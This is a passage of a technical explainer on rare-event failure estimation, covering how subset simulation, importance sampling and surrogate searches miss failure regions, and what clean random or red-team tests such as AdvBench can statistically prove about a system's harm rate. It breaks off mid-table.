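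In another of Breitung's examples, the system fails if u₁ is above 4 or u₂ is above 5, so u₁ now causes nearly all the failures. But as u₁ rises, g falls slowly at first and then quickly, while as u₂ rises, g falls quickly at first and then slowly. A configuration with u₁ = 3.5 and u₂ = 0 is half a unit from failure and has g = 0.5. One with u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2 is three units from failure but looks more dangerous because its g is only 0.3.

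Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran subset simulation on this function 100 times, with 500 configurations per stage. In 77 runs, the search never reached the neighborhood of the most probable failure. The other 23 runs tended to overestimate the failure probability. The average of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but very few individual estimates were close to the true value. For the overall average to come out that high, the 23 runs must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times the true value.

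Kinnear and DiazDelaO call subset simulation a greedy algorithm because it always exploits the configurations that currently look worst. A direction that looks unimportant at a low threshold can become the most important one at a higher threshold, and by then the search may have no configurations left in that direction. A change in the operating distribution can have the same effect. In Breitung's example, one setting follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond it. The most probable failure is in that tail, but the search follows the pattern near the center and moves along the other setting. Breitung's main objection is that a tester who uses only subset simulation can't tell from the output that anything has gone wrong.

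### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose a tester takes the point (5, 0), where the logistic example ended, and centers an importance-sampling proposal on it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both settings. Half of the tests now fail, and the importance weight depends only on u₁:

p/q = exp(12.5 − 5u₁)

The proposal covers every configuration that can occur, so the estimate is unbiased, but in practice it will almost certainly be wrong. The proposal leaves u₂ unchanged, so each test has a probability of only 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ of landing in the larger region, below u₂ = −4. In 10,000 tests, there is a 73% chance that none lands there.

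The estimates from the other 27% of runs are hardly better. A test reaches the larger region because its u₂ is unusual, but its u₁ is still typically near 5. Its weight is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶, although the region holds 99% of the failure probability. The table shows how much one such test adds to an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

| u₁ of a test in the larger region | Importance weight | Amount added to the estimate | Chance of a test at or below this u₁ in 10,000 tests |
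|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000037 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15% |
| 4 | 0.00055 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0012 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 270,000 | 27 | 1 in 11 million |

The estimate is almost four times too low at u₁ = 3 and nearly 40 times too high at u₁ = 2. Only about 3 runs in 1,000 would come within a factor of two of the truth. The average over all possible runs is correct only because extremely rare runs give estimates that are far too high, such as 27 for a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

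The tester would normally check the estimate by calculating its relative error from the spread of the observed weights. For the failures above u₁ = 5, the average squared result of a test is e²⁵ · Φ(−10) = 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 6.7 times the square of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. After 10,000 tests, the reported relative error is therefore about √(5.7/10,000), or 2.4%. The true variance also includes the larger region, which contributes e²⁵ · Φ(−4), or about 2.3 million, and raises the relative error to about 47 million percent. Nearly all of this error comes from configurations the tester will never draw, so the observed weights don't reflect it.

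More tests won't help at any realistic budget. Half of the larger region's probability lies at u₁ below 0, where this proposal produces a failure about once in 110 billion tests and random testing would produce one about every 63,000 tests. With a budget of 10,000, random testing would also miss the larger region 73% of the time, but it would usually find no failures, so its result would not suggest that the failure probability is known to within 2.4%.

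*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for a system with one setting and two failure regions on opposite sides. If the proposal is centered on one region, the estimate settles on that region's probability, and the reported error stays small unless the number of tests is enormous. For example, if failures occur above 5 or below −4 and the proposal is centered at 5, a test below −4 would have a weight of at least 10¹⁴ and be hard to overlook, but the chance of drawing one is about 1 in 10¹⁹. In Breitung's example, by contrast, the proposal sometimes reaches the missing region, but the weights there are usually too small to notice.

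*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) also warns that many failures with moderate weights can make the sample variance look reliable while the most probable failures remain unseen. Arief and colleagues add that the cross-entropy method can fail in the same way, for example when the family of proposals is too simple to cover every region. The pendulum case, where the method learned to push only one way, fits this pattern.

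### When losing a region does no harm

Breitung also tested a function with four equally probable failure regions, one in each quadrant, where failure means that |u₁ · u₂| exceeds a threshold. In 50 runs, subset simulation found one design point once, two 11 times, three 29 times and all four 9 times. Breitung concluded that this could lead to systematic underestimation of the failure probability. If each run had counted only the regions it found, the estimates would have been 27% too low on average.

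In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) disagree about this case. They ran subset simulation 10,000 times each on the same function with a slightly lower threshold and on the example in which the slope changes partway. The table gives their results with 500 configurations per stage, or roughly 5,000 tests per run.

| | Four equal regions | Two unequal regions |
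|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average estimate | 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Typical error of a single run | factor of 2.5 | factor of 78 |

With four equal regions, the average estimate of the failure probability was slightly too high, even though the search often lost some of the regions. Subset simulation multiplies the shares of configurations that pass each threshold, rather than adding up the probabilities of the regions it finds. The first share comes from random tests in all four quadrants. If the chains later lose three quadrants, the share that passes the next threshold is the same in the remaining quadrant as in all four together, so the product doesn't change.

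This argument fails when the regions differ. In the example with two unequal regions, the share of configurations passing each later threshold depends on which region the chains are in, so losing the main region changes the product. Kanjilal and Bect found that most single runs gave estimates that were far too low, although the average was almost exactly right because a minority of large overestimates balanced them. Using 4,000 configurations per stage, or about 29,000 tests per run, reduced the typical error to a factor of 5.

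Breitung is right about unequal regions, and Kanjilal and Bect are right that losing a symmetric region need not bias the failure probability. But their argument applies only to the probability, and an engineer who has to repair all four faults would still need to know about the missing ones. Their argument also depends on how subset simulation works. With importance sampling centered on one of four equal, well-separated regions, the estimate would typically settle at a quarter of the true value.

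An estimate can be correct on average over many runs and still mislead a tester who does only one. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove that a related method, which also raises a threshold in stages, gives an unbiased estimate whatever score guides it. In their experiments, two scores could still give confidence intervals that did not overlap when there were too few runs. Researchers call this "apparent bias", because the method is correct on average but looks biased in any practical number of runs.

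A missed region may also be too improbable to matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* argues that a proposal often needs to cover only the most probable regions, which is useful when finding every region would take too much computation. In Breitung's logistic example, a search that found the failures below u₂ = −4 but missed those above u₁ = 5 would lose only 0.9% of the failure probability. The proof concerns failures that become ever rarer, so that the nearest region accounts for a growing share of the failure probability. In a fixed system, a region only slightly further away can still matter, since with edges at distances of 4 and 4.2, missing the further region would lose 30% of the total. The tester also has to know that the region already found is the most probable one, which a misled search gets wrong.

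### Surrogates that stop learning too early

A search that uses a surrogate can miss a failure region because of how it chooses the next test. AK-MCS picks each test from a random pool, while other versions use an optimizer to search the whole continuous space. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) compared these approaches using the same surrogate, starting tests and stopping rule.

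Three of the test systems each had four *failure modes*, or separate conditions that cause failure, such as one setting above 3 or below −3. Yeh called a mode unlearned if the surrogate's final estimate of its probability was wrong by more than a factor of two. The table compares AK-MCS with L-BFGS-B, a common optimizer that climbs toward a maximum from several starting points. Each method ran 20 times on each system and chose one test at a time.

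| System | Settings | L-BFGS-B: a mode unlearned | L-BFGS-B: no test near a mode | AK-MCS: no test near a mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch | 2 | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Four-branch, modified | 2 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Four flat edges | 20 | 19 | 14 | 1 |

The search missed a failure region in 59 of its 60 runs with L-BFGS-B. L-BFGS-B was maximizing a criterion that combines the chance that the surrogate predicts the wrong sign with the probability density of the configuration. Such a criterion tends to be highest near the most probable part of a boundary the surrogate has already learned, and Yeh thinks most of the starting points probably led to the same place. Boundary refinement alone had a similar weakness in Moss and colleagues' tests on two squares.

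The pool helps because it contains configurations from every region in proportion to that region's probability. The optimizers also missed fewer failure regions when they chose four or eight tests at once, because they had to spread out each batch.

Across all methods and batch sizes, and including a fourth system with 100 settings, 198 of 1,660 runs ended with an unlearned mode, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability. Overestimates of the other modes could have made up the difference, but in most runs those estimates were slightly low too. In the worst run on the three systems in the table, the estimate was 17 times too low. On the system with 100 settings, four runs with another optimizer estimated a failure probability of zero, when the true value was 0.35%.

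Yeh's runs could stop early once the surrogate's own estimate of its relative error was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds. That estimate is

Σ Φ(−U(x)) / (number of pool configurations predicted to fail)

where the sum covers the whole pool and U(x) is the predicted distance from the failure edge in standard deviations. Suppose the surrogate predicts 1,000 failures in the pool and has missed another 500, each with a U of 4. According to the surrogate, each of those 500 has a 0.003% chance of being misclassified. Together they add 0.016 to the sum, so the estimated error rises by only 0.0016%, although a third of the failures are missing.

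The rule accepted 17 of the 198 runs that had an unlearned mode, with estimates between 11% and 62% too low. Thirteen of the 17 had used a pool, so pool selection doesn't guarantee against this error either. The other 181 runs used up their budget without meeting the rule. This was only a weak warning to the tester, because 992 runs that had learned every mode also ran out of budget. The 17 runs were 3.5% of the 487 that the rule accepted. That rate applies only to these systems, whose modes Yeh knew in advance, and is a poor guide to the rate for an unfamiliar system.

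Yeh also found that a better optimizer can make the estimate worse. This result comes from a model of a 23-bar truss with ten uncertain settings, which seems to have only one design point. The table gives the median estimate from 20 runs of 200 tests each. Yeh checked how often three of the optimizers came close to the best known value of their criterion. AK-MCS uses a different criterion.

| Method | Close to the best value | Estimate as a share of the true probability |
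|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 96% of checks | 31% |
| Particle swarm with L-BFGS-B | 88% | 73% |
| L-BFGS-B | 84% | 92% |
| AK-MCS | n/a | 101% |

The three optimizers placed most of their tests very close to the design point, so the surrogate wrongly predicted that failing configurations further along the edge were safe. Yeh noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and it has exceptions, but follow-up analyses on this and other systems mostly supported it. A search that concentrates its tests on the most probable failure can therefore miss part of a single region, as well as a separate one.

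### Length scales learned from one-sided data

Testers usually fit the length scale to the results so far, but in a directed search those results are not a fair sample of the space. If most of the tests come from one broad failure region where the harm score changes smoothly, the fitted length scale will be long. The surrogate then assigns low uncertainty to distant configurations, so the acquisition function is unlikely to select them, and the next round of fitting uses even more data from the same region.

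*Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation* (2023) gives this biased sampling as one reason the fitted values can be wrong, and notes that wrong values can break the guarantee that the search eventually finds the maximum. Averaging over many plausible length scales, as Snoek and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem because each is judged against the same biased data. *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (2014) gives an example with one setting and a narrow maximum. There, expected improvement with this kind of averaging became too confident and failed to find the maximum within 60 tests unless one landed on it by chance.

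Fitting the length scale to the data can prevent the search from ever succeeding. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) proves that expected improvement may never converge to the best value when the surrogate's parameters are estimated from the data. The functions used in the proof are fairly ordinary except that they are constant over some intervals, which has zero probability under a Gaussian process.

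Harm scores are often constant over large areas. A chatbot that refuses every request in a test set may score exactly 0 on all of them, and a runway detector scores 0 on every approach where it finds the runway. With a mean of zero and no noise, the variance s² that makes n observed scores most probable is

s² = yᵀR⁻¹y / n

where y is the list of scores and R is the table of correlations between the tests. If every score is 0, then s² is 0 too, whatever the length scale. The surrogate then predicts a score of 0 with no uncertainty at every configuration, including those inside a failure region that no test has reached. Fitting software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance or assuming some noise, so how much uncertainty remains in the untested areas depends on a default setting that the tester may never have looked at.

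## What makes a search less likely to miss a region?

Plain subset simulation can lose a failure region because it keeps only the configurations with the highest harm scores in the whole space. Several newer methods instead keep the most harmful configurations in each part of the space, so they still run some tests in parts that look safe early on.

### Branches and restarts

*Niching subset simulation*, which Kinnear and DiazDelaO first called branching subset simulation, divides up the space as it goes. After each stage, it works as follows:

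1. Take a small random sample of the stage's configurations.
2. For every pair in the sample, test the configuration halfway between them. If its harm score is at least as high as the lower of the pair's scores, link the pair. A lower score suggests two separate hills with a valley in between.
3. Sort the sample into groups, with many links inside each group and few between groups.
4. If there is more than one group, draw boundaries between them and continue with a separate search in each part.

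The estimated failure probability is the sum of the estimates from all the branches.

A sample of 10 configurations needs 45 additional halfway tests, and a sample of 45 needs 990. Even so, on the example with two unequal regions, the method had a smaller error than plain subset simulation with the same total number of tests. Its advantage shrank when Kinnear and DiazDelaO added 48 settings that had no effect on the harm score, which made the boundaries harder to draw. When there are many branches, some get too few configurations to continue.

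Branching doesn't help if the first batch contains no configuration on the slope leading to a region. In Breitung's "metaball" function, the harm score falls before it rises on the way to the most probable failure, so almost no random configuration leads there. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) therefore restarts the search outside the areas already explored. A chain of configurations climbs from a random start until it reaches a failure or gets stuck. The search records the endpoint and starts another chain, rejecting any configuration that the halfway test links to a recorded endpoint. If it can't find an acceptable start, it adds more and more random noise, which can carry the start across a valley of low scores. Finally, it fits a proposal distribution with one component for each failure found and uses it to estimate the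 failure probability by importance sampling.

The table shows averages over 100 runs, with each problem in its original form and in a version with 300 settings.

| Problem | Tests, 2 or 3 settings | Estimate as a share of the reference | Tests, 300 settings | Estimate as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unequal regions | 1,440 | 96% | 24,400 | 97% |
| Metaball | 2,620 | 97% | 52,500 | 98% |
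| Two masses on springs | 1,860 | 96% | 46,600 | 89% |
| Vehicle suspension | 2,220 | 108% | 28,400 | 101% |

Estimates from single runs typically varied by 4% to 12%. Random testing would need between 3 million and 76 million tests to reach a relative error of 10%.

The versions with 300 settings are easier than they sound because each original setting becomes a scaled sum of 100 or 150 new ones, so failure still depends on only two or three combinations. Only one problem really had many settings, a model of large losses on a financial portfolio. It has a single important failure region, so the extra exploration was wasted. With 102 settings, the method used 14,300 tests and its estimates varied by 12%, while a cross-entropy method used 8,200 tests and its estimates varied by 6%.

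The search also stops after finding about ten failures, a limit the tester can change. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the search will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability if the number of important regions exceeds this limit. If the estimated number of distinct regions is close to the limit, they suggest rerunning the search with a higher one. The estimate counts only regions the search has reached, so it can't reveal a region that every chain missed.

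### Separate thresholds and several proposals

In *directional subset simulation*, which Kanjilal and Bect published in May 2026, the tester divides the space in advance into wedges that spread out from the center of the operating distribution. Each wedge has its own rising threshold, so a steep slope in one wedge can't draw all the configurations away from another. The method also estimates a separate failure probability for each wedge, so an engineer can see how much each kind of failure contributes.

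On the example with two unequal regions, good wedges reduced the typical error of a single run from a factor of 78 to a factor of 3, using about 4,800 tests instead of 4,500. But when Kanjilal and Bect divided the space into left and right halves, the error was still a factor of 76. The main region then shared a wedge with half of the smaller one, and the misleading slope had the same effect as before.

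The tester therefore needs some idea of where the failures are. Without one, the tester could split every setting at its middle value, but 20 settings would then give about a million wedges, each needing its own configurations. Kanjilal and Bect suggest creating the wedges during the search, by looking for clusters among the harmful configurations, but they haven't tested this. Any method based on clusters can only separate regions the search has begun to approach.

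Helal and Elvira use several proposal distributions at once. Each proposal contributes its own most harmful configurations to the next stage, so the next stage can't be built from one proposal's results alone. The importance weight of a configuration x is p(x) divided by the average of all the proposal densities at x, so a harmful configuration gets a moderate weight if any proposal covers it well.

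One method that uses several proposals found all four failure regions in a system with a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. A competing method that also used several proposals found only the two regions closest to the center, at a distance of 4. It missed the two at a distance of 4.2, which hold about 40% of the failure probability. For the first method, the number of proposals mattered more than the number of tests. With 400 tests per round, its relative error was 34% with two proposals and 15% with four.

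Helal and Elvira's hardest problem, a version of the Rastrigin function, has dozens of scattered failure regions. With 30 proposals and about 30,000 tests, the relative error was 3.5%. But about 7% of random configurations fail on this function, so 30,000 random tests would have given an error of about 2%. They also tested up to 100 settings, but only on a function with one failure region and a flat edge. That shows the method can handle many settings, but not that it can find separate regions among them.

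### A mesh of passes and failures

All of these methods use the harm score to choose tests, and the score can be misleading. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) uses only whether each test passed or failed. When a configuration has two settings, the method joins the tested configurations into a mesh of triangles. It counts a whole triangle as safe if all three corners passed and as failing if all three failed. A triangle with mixed corners must contain part of a boundary between passing and failing configurations. The next test either splits the most probable mixed triangle or extends the mesh outward, depending on which area holds more probability.

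Breitung's logistic example can't mislead this method, because rewriting the harm score doesn't change which configurations fail. On the metaball function, the method's estimate was 11% too low after 100 tests and 2% too low after 500. Niching importance sampling used 2,620 tests on the same function.

The mesh becomes too slow to compute beyond about eight settings. More seriously, a failure region can lie entirely inside a triangle whose corners all passed. Gerasimov and Vořechovský guarantee eventual discovery only for failure regions that extend outward without limit, such as all glide angles above some value. A camera that fails only when the sun is between 5 and 8 degrees above the horizon has a bounded failure region, which the method can surround with passing tests and classify as safe.

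Their remedy is to place every tenth test where the mesh is sparsest, including inside safe triangles. On the Rastrigin function, the method needed about 2,500 tests to hit all 16 of the pockets nearest the center. The function's formula gives each of those pockets a probability of at least about 0.2%, so 2,500 random tests would hit all 16 about 96% of the time. The mesh was therefore no better than random testing at finding closed pockets of this size.

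### Measuring coverage

The mesh also provides a measure of coverage based on the probability that a configuration from the operating distribution falls outside it. This probability depends only on p(x) and the locations of the tests, so a misleading harm score can't distort it. But a configuration inside the mesh is only surrounded by tests, so the probability can approach zero while a harmful region lies undetected inside a triangle whose corners all tested safe. Gerasimov and Vořechovský acknowledge that neither a stable estimate nor a small unexplored probability guarantees that no region has been missed.

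Coverage also gets worse quickly as the number of settings grows. In a model of an oscillator with five settings, Gerasimov and Vořechovský placed many of their 1,000 tests as far as 9 standard deviations from the center, but the nearest face of the mesh was only 6.58 standard deviations away. That distance alone allows an unexplored probability as high as 3 × 10⁻⁸, about twice the failure probability they were trying to estimate.

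A simpler measure divides each setting into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges contain a test. With 20 settings and only two ranges each, there are 1,048,576 combinations, so 10,000 tests can reach fewer than 1% of them. Counting only pairs is more practical, because 20 settings form 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in total. A search could cover all 760 and still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions hold together.

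### Drawing some tests at random

*Defensive mixing* protects an importance-sampling estimate from enormous weights. The tester draws a share a of the tests from the operating distribution p(x) and the rest from the proposal q(x), so the combined proposal is

q_mix(x) = a·p(x) + (1 − a)·q(x)

q_mix(x) is never less than a·p(x), so the importance weight p(x)/q_mix(x) can never exceed 1/a, which is 10 when a = 0.1. In the earlier example with a proposal centered on the wrong region, a failure at u₁ = 0 would add 0.001 to the estimate instead of 27. Mixing in p(x) with a = 0.1 raises the average squared result of a test, which determines the variance, by at most 11%.

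But bounded weights don't ensure the search finds every region. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests with a = 0.1, and the system has a pocket of probability 10⁻⁴ that q never reaches. About 1,000 tests come from p, so the expected number of hits is 0.1 and the chance of missing the pocket is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. A single hit has a weight of 10 and adds 10/10,000 = 10⁻³ to the estimate, ten times the pocket's true probability. The estimate is still correct on average, because the overestimate in about one run in ten offsets the misses in the others.

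To have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket, the tester would need about 30,000 tests from p, or 300,000 in total if a stays at 0.1. Raising a to 0.5 would reduce the total to 60,000, but only half of those tests, instead of 90%, would go to the known regions. The chance of finding an unknown pocket depends on the number of tests from p, and mixing doesn't make any of those tests more likely to hit one.

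### Repeating the search

Repeating a search helps if each run has a reasonable chance of finding the missing region. In the example with two unequal regions, plain subset simulation reached the main region in only 23% of runs, but ten independent runs would have a 93% chance of reaching it at least once and would take about 30,000 tests in total. The estimates would also differ by large factors, which would be a sign that something was wrong.

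Repeating a search helps much less when every run makes the same mistake. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran sequential importance sampling, a close relative of subset simulation, 100 times on the vehicle suspension problem with three settings. The runs used about 1.65 million tests in total and never found a failure. The same number of random tests would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one. All 100 runs estimated a failure probability of zero, so agreement between runs of one method is weak evidence that the answer is right.

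Changing the surrogate is more informative than changing only the starting tests, because it also changes what the search assumes. In the earlier example of a narrow pocket between two tests, a shorter length scale was enough to make the pocket worth testing. A tester can fit two surrogates to the existing results, then test where they disagree. But if both surrogates use an embedding that leaves out whatever causes the failure, they will probably both miss it.

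### Planting known failures

A tester can measure how often a search misses failures by planting some failure regions and counting how many the search finds. In a simulator, planting a region only requires changing the harm score to a failing value inside it. Suppose a search finds 15 of 20 planted regions and 6 real ones. Its detection rate is about 75%, which suggests there are 8 real regions in total. With only 20 planted regions, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 91%, so the real total could be from about 7 to 12.

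This calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true. When Martin and colleagues planted gaps in digit classifiers, their search found patterned gaps more easily than scattered ones. A tester who planted only patterned gaps would therefore overestimate how well the search finds scattered ones. The planted set should include small pockets with no rise in the harm score around them, and the tester should remove every planted failure before estimating the real failure probability.

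### Matching the remedy to the problem

The best choice depends mainly on the number of settings, the kind of harm score and the cost of a test.

| Settings | Harm score | Cost of a test | Suitable remedy | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Pass/fail, or graded but misleading | High | Mesh, with some tests in safe areas | Small closed pockets |
| Few, with likely failure directions known | Graded | Moderate | Directional subset simulation | A region that shares a wedge with a steeper slope |
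| A few to hundreds | Graded | Moderate | Niching importance sampling | Regions beyond its limit, or that no chain reaches |
| Up to about 100, with few regions expected | Graded | Moderate | Several adaptive proposals | Regions with no proposal nearby |
| Any number | Either | Low | Random testing, or a large defensive share | Pockets too rare for the number of random tests |

Prompts don't fit any of the first four rows well. The halfway point between two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any text, and embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, far too many for a mesh or a full set of wedges. A developer who can run many prompts could draw a large share of them at random from past conversations and use quality-diversity search to cover known categories of harm.

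The hardest case is a system with many settings, a pass/fail score and slow tests, such as an AI agent that works for an hour on each task. None of these remedies suits it, so the tester would first need to find a graded score, reduce the number of settings or make the tests faster.

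## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 configurations at random from the operating distribution and the system handles all of them correctly. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.001 and smaller for any higher p. So either the failure probability is below one in a thousand, or the tester has seen a result that happens at most one time in 20.

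If n independent random tests find no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It holds because a system with failure probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is 3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still give a harmful answer to one request in 174.

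The rule works for any number of settings and needs no harm score or surrogate, but the tests must be independent and come from the operating distribution, and the judge must score them correctly. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. Prompts are often far from independent because testers write them from templates. Kaur calculates that when prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. By that rough correction, 3,000 prompts count as about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Extreme-value forecasts can go below 3/n, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

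### Why chosen tests don't count

The rule of three doesn't apply to a search that runs 3,000 tests without finding a failure. The rule's calculation raises 1 − p to the power of 3,000, which is correct only if every test had probability p of failing. A search doesn't meet that condition, because it uses earlier results to choose each new test.

Suppose 1% of real use falls in a harmful pocket surrounded by harmless-looking scores. The chance that 3,000 random tests all miss it is about 1 in 10 trillion. But a search whose surrogate confidently predicts safety there could miss it every time, even with 30,000 tests. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, even when an expert sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last answer.

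Importance sampling is an intermediate case. If the tester draws n tests independently from a fixed proposal distribution and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure probability under the proposal. Multiplying that bound by the largest possible importance weight gives a bound for real use. With defensive mixing at a = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, so 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 1%. About 300 of those tests come from the operating distribution, and they would have given the same bound on their own.

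### The geometric limit

Proving that no pocket exists is much harder than bounding the total failure probability. Suppose each of d settings runs from 0 to 1, so the configurations fill a unit cube, and the system may have one round pocket of radius 0.1 somewhere inside. Suppose also that results outside the pocket carry no information about where it is. Until a test hits the pocket, every result is the same as it would be for a system without one, so the search chooses the same tests in both cases. Adapting to the results therefore gives no advantage over a list of tests written in advance.

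A test hits the pocket only if it lies within 0.1 of the center. To be certain of a hit, the tester needs a test within 0.1 of every possible center, which means that balls of radius 0.1 around the tests must cover the whole cube. The cube has volume 1, so the number of tests n must satisfy

n ≥ 1/(V · 0.1ᵈ)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. It is 3.14 in two dimensions and 2.55 in ten.

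| Settings | Volume of the pocket | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.000053 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 billion |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10²¹ |

The real minimum is higher because balls that cover a cube have to overlap. Choosing tests at random doesn't avoid the limit, since a 95% chance of hitting the pocket, wherever it is, still takes at least 95% as many tests.

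This is consistent with the rule of three. If real use spreads evenly over the ten-dimensional cube, a single pocket of this size causes a failure less than once in a billion uses, and a million such pockets would together cause failures in only 0.026% of uses. Random testing puts an upper bound on the total failure rate but doesn't show where any pocket is. That bound may be enough for assessing accidents, but it isn't enough for deliberate misuse, as with Chatbot A's one bad prompt.

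### Escaping the limit with smoothness

The limit no longer applies if scores outside a pocket carry information. The simplest assumption is that the harm score changes by at most L per unit of distance. With a failure threshold of 0.7, a test that scores 0.2 rules out failures within a distance of 0.5/L. If L is 1, that distance is 0.5 and the minimum number of tests for ten settings drops from 4 billion to about 400, but if L is 5, the distance is 0.1 and the minimum is 4 billion again.

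The guarantee depends on L, and black-box tests can only show that L is at least as large as the steepest slope found so far. A tester with access to a neural network's weights can calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. For deep networks, this limit is usually too large to be useful. For example, twenty layers that can each double a distance give a limit of about a million.

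Guarantees for Gaussian processes often rest on a related assumption. Each kernel defines a space of functions and assigns every function in it a *norm*, which is larger for functions that are large or change sharply. If the harm score belongs to this space and its norm is at most B, then with noiseless tests

|h(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B · σ(x)

at every configuration x. There is no probability in this statement. If μ(x) + Bσ(x) is below the threshold, x cannot fail, and a few tests can certify a large area.

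In the earlier example of a narrow pocket between two tests, the surrogate predicted a score of 0.71 at the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A score of 2 or more counted as a failure. If the function's norm is assumed to be at most B = 2, the score there can't exceed 1.06, so the point is certainly safe. With B = 10, it could reach 2.45. A pocket 0.02 wide, in which the score climbs from 0.71 at the edges to 2 in the middle, would require a norm of at least 18,000, so almost any B small enough to be useful rules it out before testing starts. The two tests can't show that B is too small, because the smoothest function that fits them has a norm of 0.8 whether or not the pocket exists.

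Neural networks often break the assumption. Under the squared-exponential kernel, any function in the space that is exactly zero over some area, however small, is zero everywhere. The runway detector scores 0 on most approaches and 1 on others, so no value of B is large enough. Matérn kernels are less strict, but their spaces still exclude functions with jumps.

Some methods add exploration to guard against a wrong model. Zanette and colleagues give every configuration a minimum reward in proportion to its uncertainty, so a bad starting model can't keep the search returning to the same place forever. The proof by Ngo and colleagues likewise relies on their search eventually visiting every point of any finite grid, however fine. With ten settings and narrow pockets, that could take billions of tests.

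### Searching first, then auditing at random

A tester can use a surrogate without trusting its smoothness assumption, by checking its predictions with fresh random tests:

1. Run the search and fit the final surrogate.
2. Divide the configurations into a *safe part*, where the surrogate confidently predicts no failure, and a *flagged part*, which is everything else. Don't change this division afterwards.
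3. Draw a large number of configurations from the operating distribution, without testing them, and count the share in each part.
4. Draw new random configurations from each part and test them.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each part, multiply each bound by that part's share of real use, and add the results.

For the total to hold with 95% confidence, each bound needs 97.5%. A clean sample of n tests then gives 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

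Suppose a search on an imaginary landing system flags 1% of approaches, and the tester has 4,000 tests left for the audit.

| | Share of real use | Random tests | Failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged part | 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 53% | 0.53% |
| Safe part | 99% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Total | 100% | 4,000 | 500 | | 0.65% |

A bad surrogate makes the bound looser but not invalid, because the surrogate is only used to separate the configurations labeled safe from the rest. Any harmful configurations it misses are among those labeled safe, where the audit can sample them like any others.

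The improvement over plain random testing is small, though. Without the search, 4,000 random tests would typically find about 20 failures and give a bound of 0.72%. The main benefit is that the tester knows which approaches are dangerous. If the airline forbids the flagged ones, only the 0.12% remains.

The search barely reduces the number of tests needed to rule out unknown failures. The part considered safe makes up nearly all of real use, so showing that it contributes no more than one failure in a million uses would take about 3.7 million tests without a failure, however good the search was.

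A single failure in the safe part would raise the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.12% to 0.19%. The tester could instead refit the surrogate and redraw the boundary of the safe part, but would then need an entirely new set of audit tests. Repeating audits until one finds no failures also invalidates the guarantee. A safe part that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing one audit of 3,000 tests, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits.

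### How far a clean benchmark should shift belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more likely a model is to be safe. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the model has a worrying harm rate and one in which the rate is half as high. The chance of a clean benchmark under the worrying rate, divided by its chance under the lower rate, gives the factor by which the odds should change. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 0.1%, the factor is

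(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

A regulator who initially gave the worrying rate a 50% probability should lower that only to 44%. The table repeats this calculation for other rates and includes Kaur's figures for how many clean prompts it takes to change the odds tenfold.

| Worrying harm rate | Belief in it after 520 clean prompts, starting at 50% | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
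| 1% | 7% | 458 |
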